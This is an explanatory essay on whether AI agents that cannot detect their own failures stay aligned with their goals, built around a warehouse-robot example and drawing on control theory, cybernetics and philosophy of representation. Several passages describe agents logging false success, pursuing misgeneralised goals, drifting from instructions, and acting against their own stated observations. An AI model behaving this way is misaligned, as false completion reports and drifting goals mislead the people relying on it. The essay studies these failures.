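# Can agents that do not notice their own failures stay aligned with their goals when the world changes?

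## What does it mean for an agent to notice its own failure?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings to achieve a goal. It chooses its actions based on its beliefs about those surroundings, which can change without the agent receiving any sign of it. Failure awareness is an agent's ability to detect that one of its actions, plans or beliefs has gone wrong. Whether an agent without this ability can keep serving the goal people gave it is partly a question for control theory and biology, which study systems that correct themselves. It is also a practical question about present-day AI. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on long tasks never detected their first mistake in 38.5% of runs.

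A hypothetical warehouse robot has the job of restocking a shelf with boxes of batteries. It fetches the boxes from the loading dock and uses a stored map to find the shelf at the far end of aisle 2. One night, the staff move the shelf to aisle 5 and put a rack for damaged goods in its old place, but nobody updates the map. A lorry takes everything on the rack to the scrapyard every evening. The next morning, the robot drives to the end of aisle 2, puts its boxes on the rack and logs the job as done.

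### Agents, beliefs and goals

Many definitions of an agent already require it to notice the results of its actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that "perform actions, observe the effect of these actions" and use the feedback to change how they act. In its example, which is close to the warehouse one, a kitchen robot has to chop an onion but the knife is not in its usual place, so the robot should first fetch it from the new one. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes an AI agent as performing its tasks "adaptively". Read strictly, these definitions settle the question without any evidence, because a robot that unloads onto the wrong rack all week without noticing would not count as an agent. The question stays open under a less demanding definition,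 in which an agent is anything that selects its actions in pursuit of a goal, based on beliefs about the world.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) ties belief to behaviour. An agent has a given belief and goal to the extent that its actions would lead efficiently to the goal if the belief were true. The robot drives straight to the end of aisle 2 with a load of batteries, so in this sense it believes the shelf is there. Using the word this way doesn't imply that the robot has an inner life. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), a philosophical paper on the limits of self-correction, distinguishes beliefs from working hypotheses by how an agent uses them. An agent reasons from a belief without conditions and acts on it, but it draws the consequences of a working hypothesis only to decide what to check next. If the robot treated its map as a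 hypothesis, it would drive to aisle 2 to look for the shelf rather than to unload the batteries.

A plan is a sequence of actions that should reach the goal if the agent's beliefs are true. The intended goal is what the people who built or instructed the agent want it to bring about, in this case batteries on the battery shelf. The robot may pursue a different goal in practice.

Here, an environment changes when something the agent's beliefs or plans depend on becomes different. The overnight move is a silent change because it produces no error message or other notice. The robot made no mistake in forming its belief, but the move made that belief stale, meaning that it was true when formed but is now false.

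An error signal is any information that depends on the gap between the actual state of the world and the intended one. A stock count for the battery shelf is an error signal because it falls short by the number of misplaced boxes. The robot's wheel sensors confirm that it has reached the end of aisle 2, but their readings are not an error signal because they would be the same whether or not the shelf was there. An error signal can also go unused, as when a stock count sits unread on a manager's screen.

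### Four things that can fail

| What fails | In the warehouse | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| An action | The gripper loses hold of a box, which lands on the floor. | Another attempt |
| A plan | The robot fills the shelf from the front. Every box lands where the robot meant it to, and the last dozen cannot get past the first. | A different order of loading |
| A belief about the world | The map still puts the shelf in aisle 2. | A new map |
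| The goal the agent pursues | The robot works to fill whatever stands at the end of aisle 2, and would do so with a perfect map. | Retraining or new instructions |

*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, calls a problematic step an "error" and reserves "failure" for the final outcome of a run, because agents recover from some of their errors. The table uses "failure" more broadly, so a dropped box counts as a failure of an action even if the robot picks it up again.

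On the morning after the move, the robot has no failed action to notice. Its motors, gripper and route all work, and its plan would be good if the map were right. A robot that checks only whether each movement went as commanded would find nothing wrong, even though its checks were accurate.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a goal can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the goal people give a system is an imperfect proxy for what they intended, while in goal misgeneralisation, the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. If the robot's makers had rewarded it for every box that left the loading dock, it might have learned to dump boxes anywhere, which would be misspecification. The last row of the table is a case of misgeneralisation, which has also happened in a real experiment. Researchers trained an agent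 to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. A robot that had only seen the shelf at the end of aisle 2 could learn "take the boxes to the end of aisle 2" in the same way, because during training that goal and the intended one would always have led it to the same place.

### Detecting, diagnosing, responding and reporting

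Suppose the robot's camera reads "damaged goods" where the robot expected "batteries". If the robot registers the mismatch, it has detected a failure but not yet found the cause. It may have taken a wrong turn, someone may have swapped the labels, or the shelf may have moved. If the robot wrongly attributes the mismatch to its wheels, it will recalibrate them and return to the same rack. Even with the right diagnosis, it may be unable to respond, because it cannot search for a shelf or lacks permission to edit the map. And if it does find aisle 5, it may carry on there without reporting the problem with yesterday's boxes, which are on the lorry by now. The entry "done" in its log is then a false success, a report that a task is complete when the state of the world shows otherwise.

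*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these abilities separately. The researchers collected 619 failed runs by six AI models that operate desktop computers, and annotators marked the decisive mistake in each. The researchers then restored the computer to its state at the mistake, or up to 25 steps after it, and let the same model continue. They did this three times for each of 2,250 states: with no hint, with a warning that an earlier error existed, and with a warning that also gave the error's location and type.

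Without a hint, the models flagged that something was wrong in 20% to 38% of cases, depending on the model, and the best of them completed the task in 24%. Telling them that there was an error helped, but it produced only about a third of the extra recoveries they achieved when they were also told where the error was. A good part of the difficulty was therefore in tracing a known failure to its source. Repair was also hard, and the strongest models still failed on more than half of the runs when they knew the location. In 67% of the attempts that involved several applications, the agent patched what it could see on the screen and never went back to the application where the error began.

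An agent can also recognize a problem and still not act on what it knows. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a language model that moves through a simple grid world, reasoning in text before each step. In three cases where it ran into a wall, the model correctly reported that its chosen direction was blocked and then took it anyway. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how common this is, but they do show that an agent may report a problem accurately and not act on the report.

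### Incompetence, misalignment and the old map

An incompetent agent pursues the right goal with poor results, whereas a misaligned agent pursues a wrong one and may do so very well. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes capability failure, in which an agent in unfamiliar conditions no longer does anything sensible, from goal misgeneralisation, in which it keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. Goal misgeneralisation might be the more dangerous of the two, since the agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

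The robot with the old map doesn't fit either description well. It has the skills it needs and moves purposefully, but it spends all day delivering good batteries to a rack bound for the scrapyard. A visitor could reasonably conclude that someone had told it to scrap the batteries.

A formula for how agents choose actions, which *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* uses, makes the resemblance easier to understand:

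P(a | b, g) ∝ exp(−β · Q_g(b, a))

The left side is the probability that an agent with belief b and goal g takes action a. Q_g(b, a) is the estimated effort of reaching the goal after that action, starting from the state the agent believes it is in, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the option that takes less effort. The formula does not include the actual state of the world. (This makes no difference in the paper's own setting, where agents know everything and perceive correctly.) Suppose the robot's map shows that it would drive 20 metres in total if it heads for aisle 2, and 60 if it heads for aisle 5, because it would have to come back. With β at 0.05 per metre, the robot favours aisle 2 by about 7 to 1. Doubling β makes the robot a better planner, but it also raises the odds that it heads for aisle 2, which is the wrong aisle, to about 55 to 1.

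Belief and goal affect the choice only through the cost. A robot that aims to fill the battery shelf and believes the shelf is in aisle 2 faces the same costs as a robot that aims to load the damaged-goods rack and knows where the rack is, so the two will behave alike. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad, and an observer who is sure of an agent's goals can infer its beliefs from its actions. With AI systems the observer is often unsure of both, which leaves any reading of the behaviour "very underdetermined".

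Giving both robots an accurate map can distinguish the cases. The one with the stale belief will go to aisle 5, and the one with the wrong goal will keep loading the rack, perhaps by a shorter route. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this point more generally, for agents that plan with an internal model of the world. A better model should reduce incompetence, but if the agent's way of scoring outcomes is biased, the same improvement lets it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

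It is not always clear whether a failure concerns an agent's goal or its capability. By the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a failure concerns the goal only if the system was capable of achieving the intended one, and otherwise it counts as a failure of capability. A robot that could read shelf labels but never looks at them arguably has the capability, and its behaviour fits another goal, even though only its map is wrong. In real settings, according to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), a wrong goal may often come with a failure of capability, so the two can be hard to tell apart.

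Some of the disagreement is over the word "aligned". The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes intended behaviour, goals and values under alignment, with the current emphasis on behaviour. Judged by its behaviour, the robot is misaligned from the first box it puts on the rack. In a narrower usage, an agent is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, and its mistakes about the world are failures of knowledge. The robot is then still aligned while it fills the scrap lorry. Anyone who argues that agents must notice their own failures to stay aligned has to specify which usage they mean.

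### Three claims

They also have to specify what they think the agent needs. The argument can rest on any of three claims:

1. The signal claim: some error signal must reach whatever steers the agent.
2. The self-detection claim: the agent itself must do the detecting.
3. The sufficiency claim: an agent that detects its failures will stay aligned.

The robot's own software, a scheduling program or a supervisor with a remote control may steer it. According to the signal claim, if none of them gets any information about the missing batteries, the boxes will reach aisle 5 only by luck. How soon that matters presumably depends on how often shelves move.

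The self-detection claim is stronger, because an agent cannot detect a failure unless it receives some signal of it. Gomila and Müller (2012) came close to this claim in *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems*, where they wrote that autonomy requires self-monitoring and "internal error detection". The agent would check whether its behaviour matches the relevant intention and whether it carries out that behaviour as intended. A box that sits straight on the damaged-goods rack passes the second check. The rival view is that an external check would do as well, such as a barcode scanner at the end of the aisle or a clerk who counts stock. Self-detection may also be unnecessary if the agent's policy is broad enough. Van Duijn and colleagues allow that an agent could cope with change by having a policy general enough for every situation in its domain, instead of recognising when its policy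 needs to change. A robot that looked for the battery label afresh each morning would have no stored map to become outdated, but it is hard to say whether it would be detecting its own errors or just avoiding that one.

A robot whose goal is to fill whatever stands at the end of aisle 2 poses a problem for the claim that noticing failures is sufficient for staying aligned. A clerk finds the boxes of batteries on the rack there and carries them to aisle 5. The robot returns to inspect its work, detects that the rack is empty, correctly infers that someone removed the boxes, and fills the rack again. It has noticed and repaired a failure by the standard of its own goal. A defender of the claim can reply that the robot missed the failure that mattered, which was in the goal itself, and that full failure awareness would include it. But then the robot needs some access to what the warehouse staff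 intended, and it has to care about the difference between that and its own goal.

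## Why might pursuing a goal require detecting one's own errors?

The case for the signal claim, that some error signal must reach whatever steers the agent, has four premises:

1. Which action serves a goal depends on the state of the world.
2. The state of the world changes in ways the agent cannot fully predict.
3. Without an error signal, the agent's beliefs cannot follow those changes.
4. The agent chooses its actions on the basis of its beliefs.

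If all four are true, the agent's actions will eventually stop serving the goal, as the warehouse robot's did when the staff moved the shelf.

Each of the first three premises has exceptions. Some actions work in any state the world is likely to be in. If the staff put a battery shelf in every aisle, the robot could unload in any of them. A population of simple organisms can succeed without sensing anything if its members' behavior varies enough that some always suit the conditions. The second premise fails in a world that does not change or changes on a schedule. A robot that knows the shelf will move on the first of each month needs only a calendar to update its map.

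The third premise is the most doubtful, because an agent can learn about a change without learning about an error. Suppose the staff send the robot a message whenever they move a shelf. The message would keep the robot's map accurate, but it is not an error signal, because it would arrive even if the robot had never misplaced a box. It is safer to claim only that an agent must learn about either every change that matters or its own errors. Learning about errors has the advantage that nobody has to foresee what will go wrong. A stock count comes up short whether the shelf has moved, someone has swapped the labels or the gripper is dropping boxes. However, some batteries may already be on the lorry by the time of the count.

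The argument would hold even if something other than the agent detected the errors, so the claim that agents must detect their own errors needs a further premise. The most ambitious candidate comes from the philosophy of representation.

### Purpose as the correction of error

The idea that purpose depends on error signals grew out of an attempt during the Second World War to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project was not a success, but it led the mathematician Norbert Wiener to think about purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback, in which a system acts to shrink the gap between its current state and its goal. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) used this idea to define "teleological" behaviour as behaviour controlled by error, the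 difference between the object's present state and the final state that an observer interprets as its purpose. A target-seeking torpedo fits this definition, but a clock doesn't, even though people designed it for a purpose, because it isn't moving towards any particular final condition.

Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but their classification includes purposeful behaviour without it. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that nerve impulses from its eyes probably don't have time to alter the movement. An engineer can also set a machine to hit a luminous object even if the machine can't detect light. Both act in an open loop, which means they receive no information about the results of their actions while they act. A target-seeking torpedo acts in a closed loop because it keeps receiving this information.

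The claim that signals from the goal are necessary "at some time" allows for these cases. The snake saw the frog before it struck, and the frog couldn't go far in the fraction of a second the strike took. The machine never received a signal, but presumably the engineer who aimed it did. That fits the claim about signals if the engineer counts as part of what steers the machine, but it doesn't support the claim that an agent must detect its own errors.

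The same paper contains an early warning that detecting errors is not enough to reach a goal. A machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal to turn back, and overshoot further in the other direction, until its swings are so wide that it misses the light. The paper compares this with what happens in patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in controlling movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more as the glass nears the mouth. Error signals reach the patient's muscles, but the resulting corrections cause the water to spill.

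### When an agent stops trying

A torpedo's pursuit ends at the target. Many goals have no such natural end, and the agent has to judge when to stop. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, made the conditions for dropping a goal central to their theory of intention. Their basic notion is the persistent goal, which Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out in logical notation. An agent x has a persistent goal to bring about a condition φ, such as "the batteries are on the battery shelf", if three things hold:

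1. x has chosen a future in which φ, false at present, becomes true.
2. x believes that φ is currently false, or BEL(x, ¬φ).
3. x will not drop the goal until it believes either that φ is true, BEL(x, φ), or that φ will never be true, BEL(x, □¬φ).

BEL stands for "believes", ¬ for "not" and □ for "always".

Either of two beliefs allows an agent to drop its commitment, and neither has to be correct. After the robot puts its last box on the damaged-goods rack, it wrongly believes that the batteries are on the battery shelf, so it drops the goal. Dropping it breaks no rule of rational commitment.

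Cohen and Levesque also had a theorem linking commitment to success, and its proof shows why error detection matters. They assume that no agent keeps a goal forever. A committed agent drops a goal only once it believes that the goal has been achieved or never will be, so if it never comes to believe the goal is impossible, it must at some point believe the goal has been achieved. If the agent is also "competent" about this goal, meaning that it never believes the goal achieved when it isn't, then the goal really has been achieved. Without competence, it follows only that the agent will believe it has succeeded.

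Munindar Singh objected that the theorem never requires the agent to do anything, so a very unlikely event would have to happen merely because a competent agent had committed itself to it. Creel and colleagues fixed this by assuming that agents do not put off acting forever, but their version still requires the agent to be right about whether its plan is working. An agent has no reason to retry unless it knows that its attempt has failed. If it knows this and still thinks success is possible, then in their version it keeps its commitment and is disposed to try again.

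False beliefs can also break up a shared pursuit. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes one driver leading another until the second knows the way home. If the follower pulls over with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way, and drive on. Under the joint commitment the paper proposes, a driver who finds out that the goal is achieved or impossible must let the other know before giving up the goal, since the other might have no way to find out alone.

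The agents in this logic have perfect introspection, so they are never wrong about what they believe or want, but they can still be wrong about the world. If the robot could inspect its own beliefs perfectly, it would find the belief that the shelf is in aisle 2, but it could not tell from that inspection that the belief was out of date.

### Goal drift as failed self-regulation

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, apply cybernetics, the science of control and communication that Wiener helped to found, to agents built on language models. They begin with the feedback principle:

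u(t) = K(r(t) − y(t))

The reference r(t) is the value the system should maintain, y(t) is its actual output, u(t) is the correction, and K sets the correction's strength. A heater with K at half a kilowatt per degree, set to 20°C in a room at 16°C, would deliver 2 kilowatts. If the correction does not depend on the output, disturbances accumulate without limit unless the controlled system is stable by itself. That exception matters for the four-premise argument because some surroundings correct errors without the agent's help, as when a box dropped crookedly on a chute still slides to the bottom.

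Goal drift is a gradual departure of an agent's behaviour from the goal it was given. Wang and colleagues treat it as a failure of homeostasis, the self-regulation that keeps a body's temperature and other vital quantities within safe limits. A language-model agent works from a context, a running text that contains its instructions and everything that has happened since. As tool outputs and error messages pile up, the instructions have less and less influence. A coding agent may end up focusing on getting the current block to compile or passing the next test, and neglect the interface in its original specification.

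The comparison with a body is helpful up to a point. A thermostat's setting does not fade as the room warms up, so the device always compares the temperature with the right value. An agent whose instructions have lost their influence has the wrong reference, so it could check its work carefully against what it now takes the task to be and find no error. One proposed remedy is to put the original specification back into the context at regular intervals, which works only if a faithful copy is stored where the drift can't alter it. Another is a slower outer loop that revises the goal or consults a person when ordinary corrections keep failing.

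The paper also describes "feedback blindness", in which a failed test appears in the agent's context but the agent repeats its old plan. It recommends that the software around the model reject any edit after a failed test unless the agent has first written a diagnosis. It also advises agents to treat documentation and other prior knowledge about their surroundings as hypotheses and test them with low-effort exploratory actions, since an agent that treats them as settled cannot detect when they become outdated. This is a position paper, and its account of drift is more a proposal for how to think about agents than a finding about how often they drift or why.

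### Can a system represent the world if it cannot detect its errors?

The philosopher Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, gives a reason why the agent itself has to detect its errors. An internal state represents something when it is about that thing, and so can be true or false. In his view, a state represents something for a system only if that system could detect that the state was in error.

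He arrives at this by considering the trouble other theories have explaining mistakes. One family of theories holds that an internal state represents whatever it corresponds to. But suppose a state that should represent cows also occurs when a horse is in view on a dark night. It then corresponds to "cow or horse on a dark night" and is never wrong. One well-known reply is that horses trigger the state only because cows do, and not the other way round, so the horses can count as errors. Another is that evolutionary history determines what the state is for.

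Bickhard objects that only an outside observer could apply these tests. A frog that snaps at a pebble cannot use the evolutionary history of its fly detector to discover its mistake. He also thinks the test based on cows and horses counts too much as misrepresentation. A poison molecule can trigger activity in a cell by mimicking one of the body's own transmitter molecules, and it can do so only because the real transmitter can. The poison is therefore related to the transmitter as the horse is to the cow, but there is no reason to say the cell has misrepresented anything.

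Bickhard's alternative starts from action. A frog that sees a fly could flick its tongue, and if it also sees a hawk's shadow, it could jump into the water. Each option indicates the internal state the frog should end up in. If the frog flicks its tongue and does not enter the indicated state, the mismatch is internal to the frog, so it can influence what the frog does next without the frog comparing a representation with the outside world. The frog's expectation presupposes that its surroundings meet the conditions for the expected result, so a failed interaction shows that at least one of those conditions was not met. Bickhard argues that if a system could not detect its representational errors, those errors could not guide its actions, and it could not in general learn to represent anything new.

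Suppose the warehouse robot expects only that its gripper will register the weight of a box coming off at the end of aisle 2. This happens at the damaged-goods rack, so the expectation is correct, since it presupposed only a surface that could hold a box. The theory therefore has the odd consequence that the robot has no false belief about the battery shelf, because it never represented that shelf. If it had a camera and an expectation about what the label would read, it could be wrong and could find out.

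*Error detection is not necessary for representation*, an article in the journal *Mind & Language*, argues that it is unmotivated and too strong to require that a system be able to detect its own errors in order to represent anything. Its counterexamples are visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for instance, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after the viewer measures them. A natural explanation is that the visual system represents the lines as unequal. But if that system can't detect its mistake, the requirement implies that it represents nothing, which rules out this explanation.

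A defender could answer that the viewer can check with a ruler, so the person as a whole can detect the error even if the visual system can't. Whether a system detects its own errors then depends largely on what counts as part of the system. The same difficulty arises for artificial agents. A language model that never detects its own bugs might be part of a larger system that does, using a test suite. Whether the test suite counts as self-detection or an external check depends on whether one includes it in the system.

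*Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* answers the charge that the condition is unmotivated by appealing to coherence checking, in which a system compares its representations with one another. If a mechanism contains such checks or interacts with them, whether a representation is true makes a causal difference to the system. The robot could check its map against its camera using only its own representations. If it instead checked the map against a stock database copied from the map, the two would agree even when both were wrong. The causal difference that coherence checks make is a good reason to want error detection in any system that represents. It seems to me a weaker reason to conclude that a system without error detection represents nothing, and the illusions count against that conclusion.

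An agent that cannot detect its own errors may not have a goal with which it could be aligned or misaligned. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical robot programmed to fire a laser at anything that registers as blue. If it is fitted with lenses that invert colours, it will shoot at yellow objects instead. It won't notice or correct the error, because its program contains nothing about doing so. A version with human-level intelligence would realise that it was shooting yellow objects and failing at its original goal. It is natural to describe the intelligent robot as having the goal of getting rid of blue things, but in the simple robot's case that goal might exist only in its designer's mind.

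*Intentions*, a section of Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, takes a position between these. On this view, to have a goal, a system needs a description of an end state and a mechanism that makes it persist until it reaches that state. A robot with a picture of a full battery shelf would have a goal by this standard, even if it compared the shelf with the picture poorly. The behavioural account of belief from the previous section is even more permissive, since it requires no such description.

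On every account, the warehouse suffers the same losses because the robot isn't achieving the goal the staff intended. The accounts differ over what kind of fault this is. If the robot has no goal of its own, it is a faulty tool, and it makes no sense to ask whether it has stayed aligned with its goal. If it does have a goal, we still have to ask which goal that is.

### Does every good regulator contain a model?

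Control theory seems to offer another argument that successful agents must keep track of the world. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system within desired limits, as a thermostat does for a room. By "model" they meant that there is a structure-preserving map from the system to the regulator, so the regulator behaves like a coarse version of the system. A thermostat with two states, "too cold" and "warm enough", would be a very coarse version of a room with thousands of possible temperatures. They concluded that designing a regulator without first building a model was pointless.

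Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the 1970 theorem does not prove what its title states. It covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". For example, a regulator that chose at random between two equally good responses could succeed without mirroring the system. Attempts to extend the theorem beyond its simple setting have often needed strong assumptions. Researchers in artificial life have also built many agents that perform their tasks with no apparent internal model.

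Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem, which applies to every good regulator but uses a weaker definition of "model". Their agent has an internal state x, which determines its action r(x). After the agent acts, it receives a sensor reading s and moves to a new state u(x, s). The environment has a state y. An observer chooses a "good set" G of pairs (x, y) that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if G has a non-empty subset R that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

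The observer can then treat each internal state as a belief:

ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) ∈ R }

When the agent is in state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x. These beliefs also have to change sensibly. Let update(B, a, s) be the set of states the environment could now be in, given that it was previously in one of the states in B, the agent took action a and the reading was s. The requirement is:

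update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s))

The agent may forget things, so its new belief can be vaguer than the evidence warrants, but it can't rule out a state that the evidence leaves open. The theorem is that the agent is a good regulator exactly when the observer can interpret it in this way, with beliefs that always imply its goal is satisfied.

Suppose the warehouse robot's only internal variable is the aisle on its map, and a pair of map and shelf locations is good when the two match. If the staff never move the shelf, the pair (map 2, shelf 2) never changes. The robot is then a good regulator without any sensors, and the observer can say that it believes the shelf is in aisle 2. If the staff move the shelf to aisle 5 and the map stays the same, the pair becomes (map 2, shelf 5), which is not good, so the robot is not a good regulator of this warehouse from that starting point. If a scanner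 reports the move at once and the map changes with the shelf, the pair becomes (map 5, shelf 5), and regulation succeeds again. The third premise of the argument therefore holds in the warehouse where the staff move the shelf and is irrelevant where they never do.

The belief that the theorem attributes to a machine can also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which does its job just by being there. It has only one internal state, so its attributed belief never changes, however complicated the house is. A detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects is at the other extreme, and the beliefs attributed to the detective would reflect real knowledge of the case. Virgo and colleagues do not share Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a designer has to start with a model. The theorem doesn't show that an agent must contain anything that compares its beliefs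 with the world. The observer chooses both the goal and the set R, so a different observer could attribute different beliefs to the same machine. The theorem also applies only to deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and Virgo and colleagues say that the extension to random systems is not obvious.

The formalism describes the robot with the old map fairly well. Virgo and colleagues define a "subjective good regulator" as an agent whose goal is always satisfied according to the beliefs attributed to it, and those beliefs may concern an environment other than the real one. The robot meets this definition, relative to the warehouse before the move, each morning that it delivers batteries to the damaged-goods rack. Now suppose the robot has a camera that reads "damaged goods" at the end of aisle 2. That reading was impossible there in the old warehouse, so update(B, a, s) is empty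 and any next belief satisfies the requirement. The theorem therefore allows the robot either to change its map or to keep it.

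## How far does an agent drift when it gets no news of its errors?

If an agent receives no error signal, its actions will eventually stop serving its goal, but the four premises don't settle how soon or by how much. That depends on what happens to an error once it has occurred. A simple model makes the differences clear. Let x(t) be the gap between the actual state of the world and the intended one at step t:

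x(t+1) = a · x(t) + noise

The noise is a new random disturbance at each step, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The gap starts at 0, and a is the share of it that carries over to the next step. The agent can't see x, so its actions don't depend on x.

Suppose the warehouse robot brings the same number of boxes to the battery shelf every day, equal to the average number that customers take. The gap is the number of boxes above or below the intended stock, and the noise comes from daily variation in how many boxes customers take. If customers ignore how full the shelf is, a shortage today is still there tomorrow, and *a* is 1. If they take more from a full shelf and fewer from a nearly empty one, the gap shrinks without any correction from the robot, by a tenth each day if *a* is 0.9. But a nearly empty shelf could also make customers stock up before the batteries run out, while a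 full one lets them put off buying. The gap then grows, by a tenth each day if *a* is 1.1.

A disturbance from k days ago has passed through k multiplications by a, so it adds a^(2k) to the variance of today's gap. The variance after n days is the sum of these terms:

1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2(n−1))

Its square root is the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the gap:

| Days without news | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
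|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 256 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 10 | about 30,000 |

A robot that saw the gap every day and could cancel it would be left with only the latest disturbance, so its typical gap would be 1 in all three columns. Being blind is therefore nearly harmless if the surroundings correct errors, costly if they keep them, and ruinous if they amplify them. (A real shelf would be empty or overflowing long before the gap reached 256 boxes, and the model would no longer apply.)

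These figures assume that the disturbances average out to zero, but the effects of a stale belief don't. Suppose a new customer starts taking one extra box every day, and the robot goes on delivering the old average. After 50 days, the average shortage is about 10 boxes if a is 0.9, 50 if a is 1, and 1,164 if a is 1.1. With a at 0.9, the shortage levels off at 10 because customers then leave one more box on the shelf each day than they otherwise would. Surroundings that correct errors therefore limit the damage from an unnoticed change but don't undo it.

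### How much news is enough?

An agent can keep the gap under control without seeing all of it. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, studied the same model with a correction u(t), which the agent subtracts at each step:

x(t+1) = a · x(t) + noise − u(t)

A sensor sees the gap but can send the agent only a short message about it. The data-rate theorem, of which researchers have proved several versions, gives the minimum length. When a is 1 or more, keeping the gap bounded takes, on average, more than

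log₂(a) bits per step

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The minimum is 0.14 bits per step for a = 1.1 and 1 bit for a = 2. For a = 1 the formula gives zero, so any steady supply of news is enough, however thin, but silence is not.

Each daily step multiplies the range in which the gap could lie by a, and a yes-or-no answer can cut that range in half. If a is 1.1, the range grows by a factor of 1.95 in seven days and 2.14 in eight, so one answer a week can keep up with the growth, but one every eight days can't.

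If there are several gaps at once, only those that grow matter. For noise-free linear systems, *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the general minimum information rate as the sum of the logarithms of the system's unstable eigenvalues, the factors by which errors grow in different directions. If a warehouse has a thousand shelves that don't affect each other, and errors shrink on all but one, the robot needs news only of that one to keep every gap bounded.

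Kostina and colleagues describe a rule that can limit an agent's error using one bit of feedback per step. Suppose the gap grows by a factor of a each step, no disturbance is larger than 1, and the agent knows that the gap is no larger than some number C. The sensor reports only whether the gap is positive or negative. The agent corrects by (a/2) · C in the opposite direction, after which the gap can be no larger than (a/2) · C + 1. If a is 1.1 and C starts at 4, this bound falls to 3.2, then 2.76, then 2.52, and settles at about 2.2. With the same disturbances, a blind agent could be off by 1,164 after 50 steps. One bit helps less when errors grow faster. The bound settles at 20 when a is 1.9, and keeps growing when a is 2.

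The rule depends on a belief about the largest possible disturbance, and it can fail badly if that belief is wrong. Once the limit has settled at 2.2, the agent makes corrections of about 1.2. If an unusually large disturbance pushes the gap above about 12, the gap grows by more than 1.2 per step, and the agent keeps falling behind even though it receives an accurate error signal at every step.

Kostina and colleagues solve this by having the sensor occasionally use its bit to report whether the gap is still within the range the agent assumes. If it isn't, the agent stops correcting while the sensor tests much wider ranges, one after another, until one contains the gap. They prove that this keeps the gap bounded with one bit per step for any a from 1 up to 2, even if disturbances can be arbitrarily large. They also cite an earlier proof that a fixed measuring scale, however fine, fails under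 such disturbances. The agent therefore needs news about its errors and about whether they still fall within the range it assumes.

This is good evidence for the signal claim, at least where errors persist or grow. It doesn't support the claim that the agent must detect its own errors, because the sensor does all the detecting, and a person could serve as the sensor. The rule also depends on the agent knowing a and on its corrections working as intended. A robot still working from the old layout of aisle 5 has no such guarantee. If it responded to a shortage by taking more boxes to the damaged-goods rack, no number of bits about the shortage would help until it also learned where the shelf was.

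### Information and control

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, derived a more general limit, which doesn't depend on how errors grow. They measure control by how far it reduces uncertainty about the state of a system. Their measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x. A switch that is equally likely to be up or down has an entropy of 1 bit, and a switch that is certainly down has an entropy of 0. The bound is:

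ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

ΔH(closed) is the entropy that an agent removes when it has information about the system, and ΔH(open) is the most that any agent could remove without it. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's initial state X and the agent's action C, which measures how much the agent's choice depends on the state. Each bit of this information lets the agent remove at most one bit of entropy more than ΔH(open).

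A switch should be down but is equally likely to be up or down, and an agent can only flip it or leave it. If the agent can't see the switch, either action leaves both positions equally likely, so ΔH(open) is 0. An agent that sees the switch perfectly gains 1 bit of information and can remove 1 bit of entropy by flipping the switch only when it is up.

Now suppose the agent sees the switch through a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. If it trusts the sensor, the switch ends up down with probability 0.9. The remaining entropy is:

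−0.9 · log₂(0.9) − 0.1 · log₂(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

The agent has removed 0.53 bits, exactly as much information as the sensor provided. A sensor that is right nine times out of ten therefore provides only about half as much information as a perfect one.

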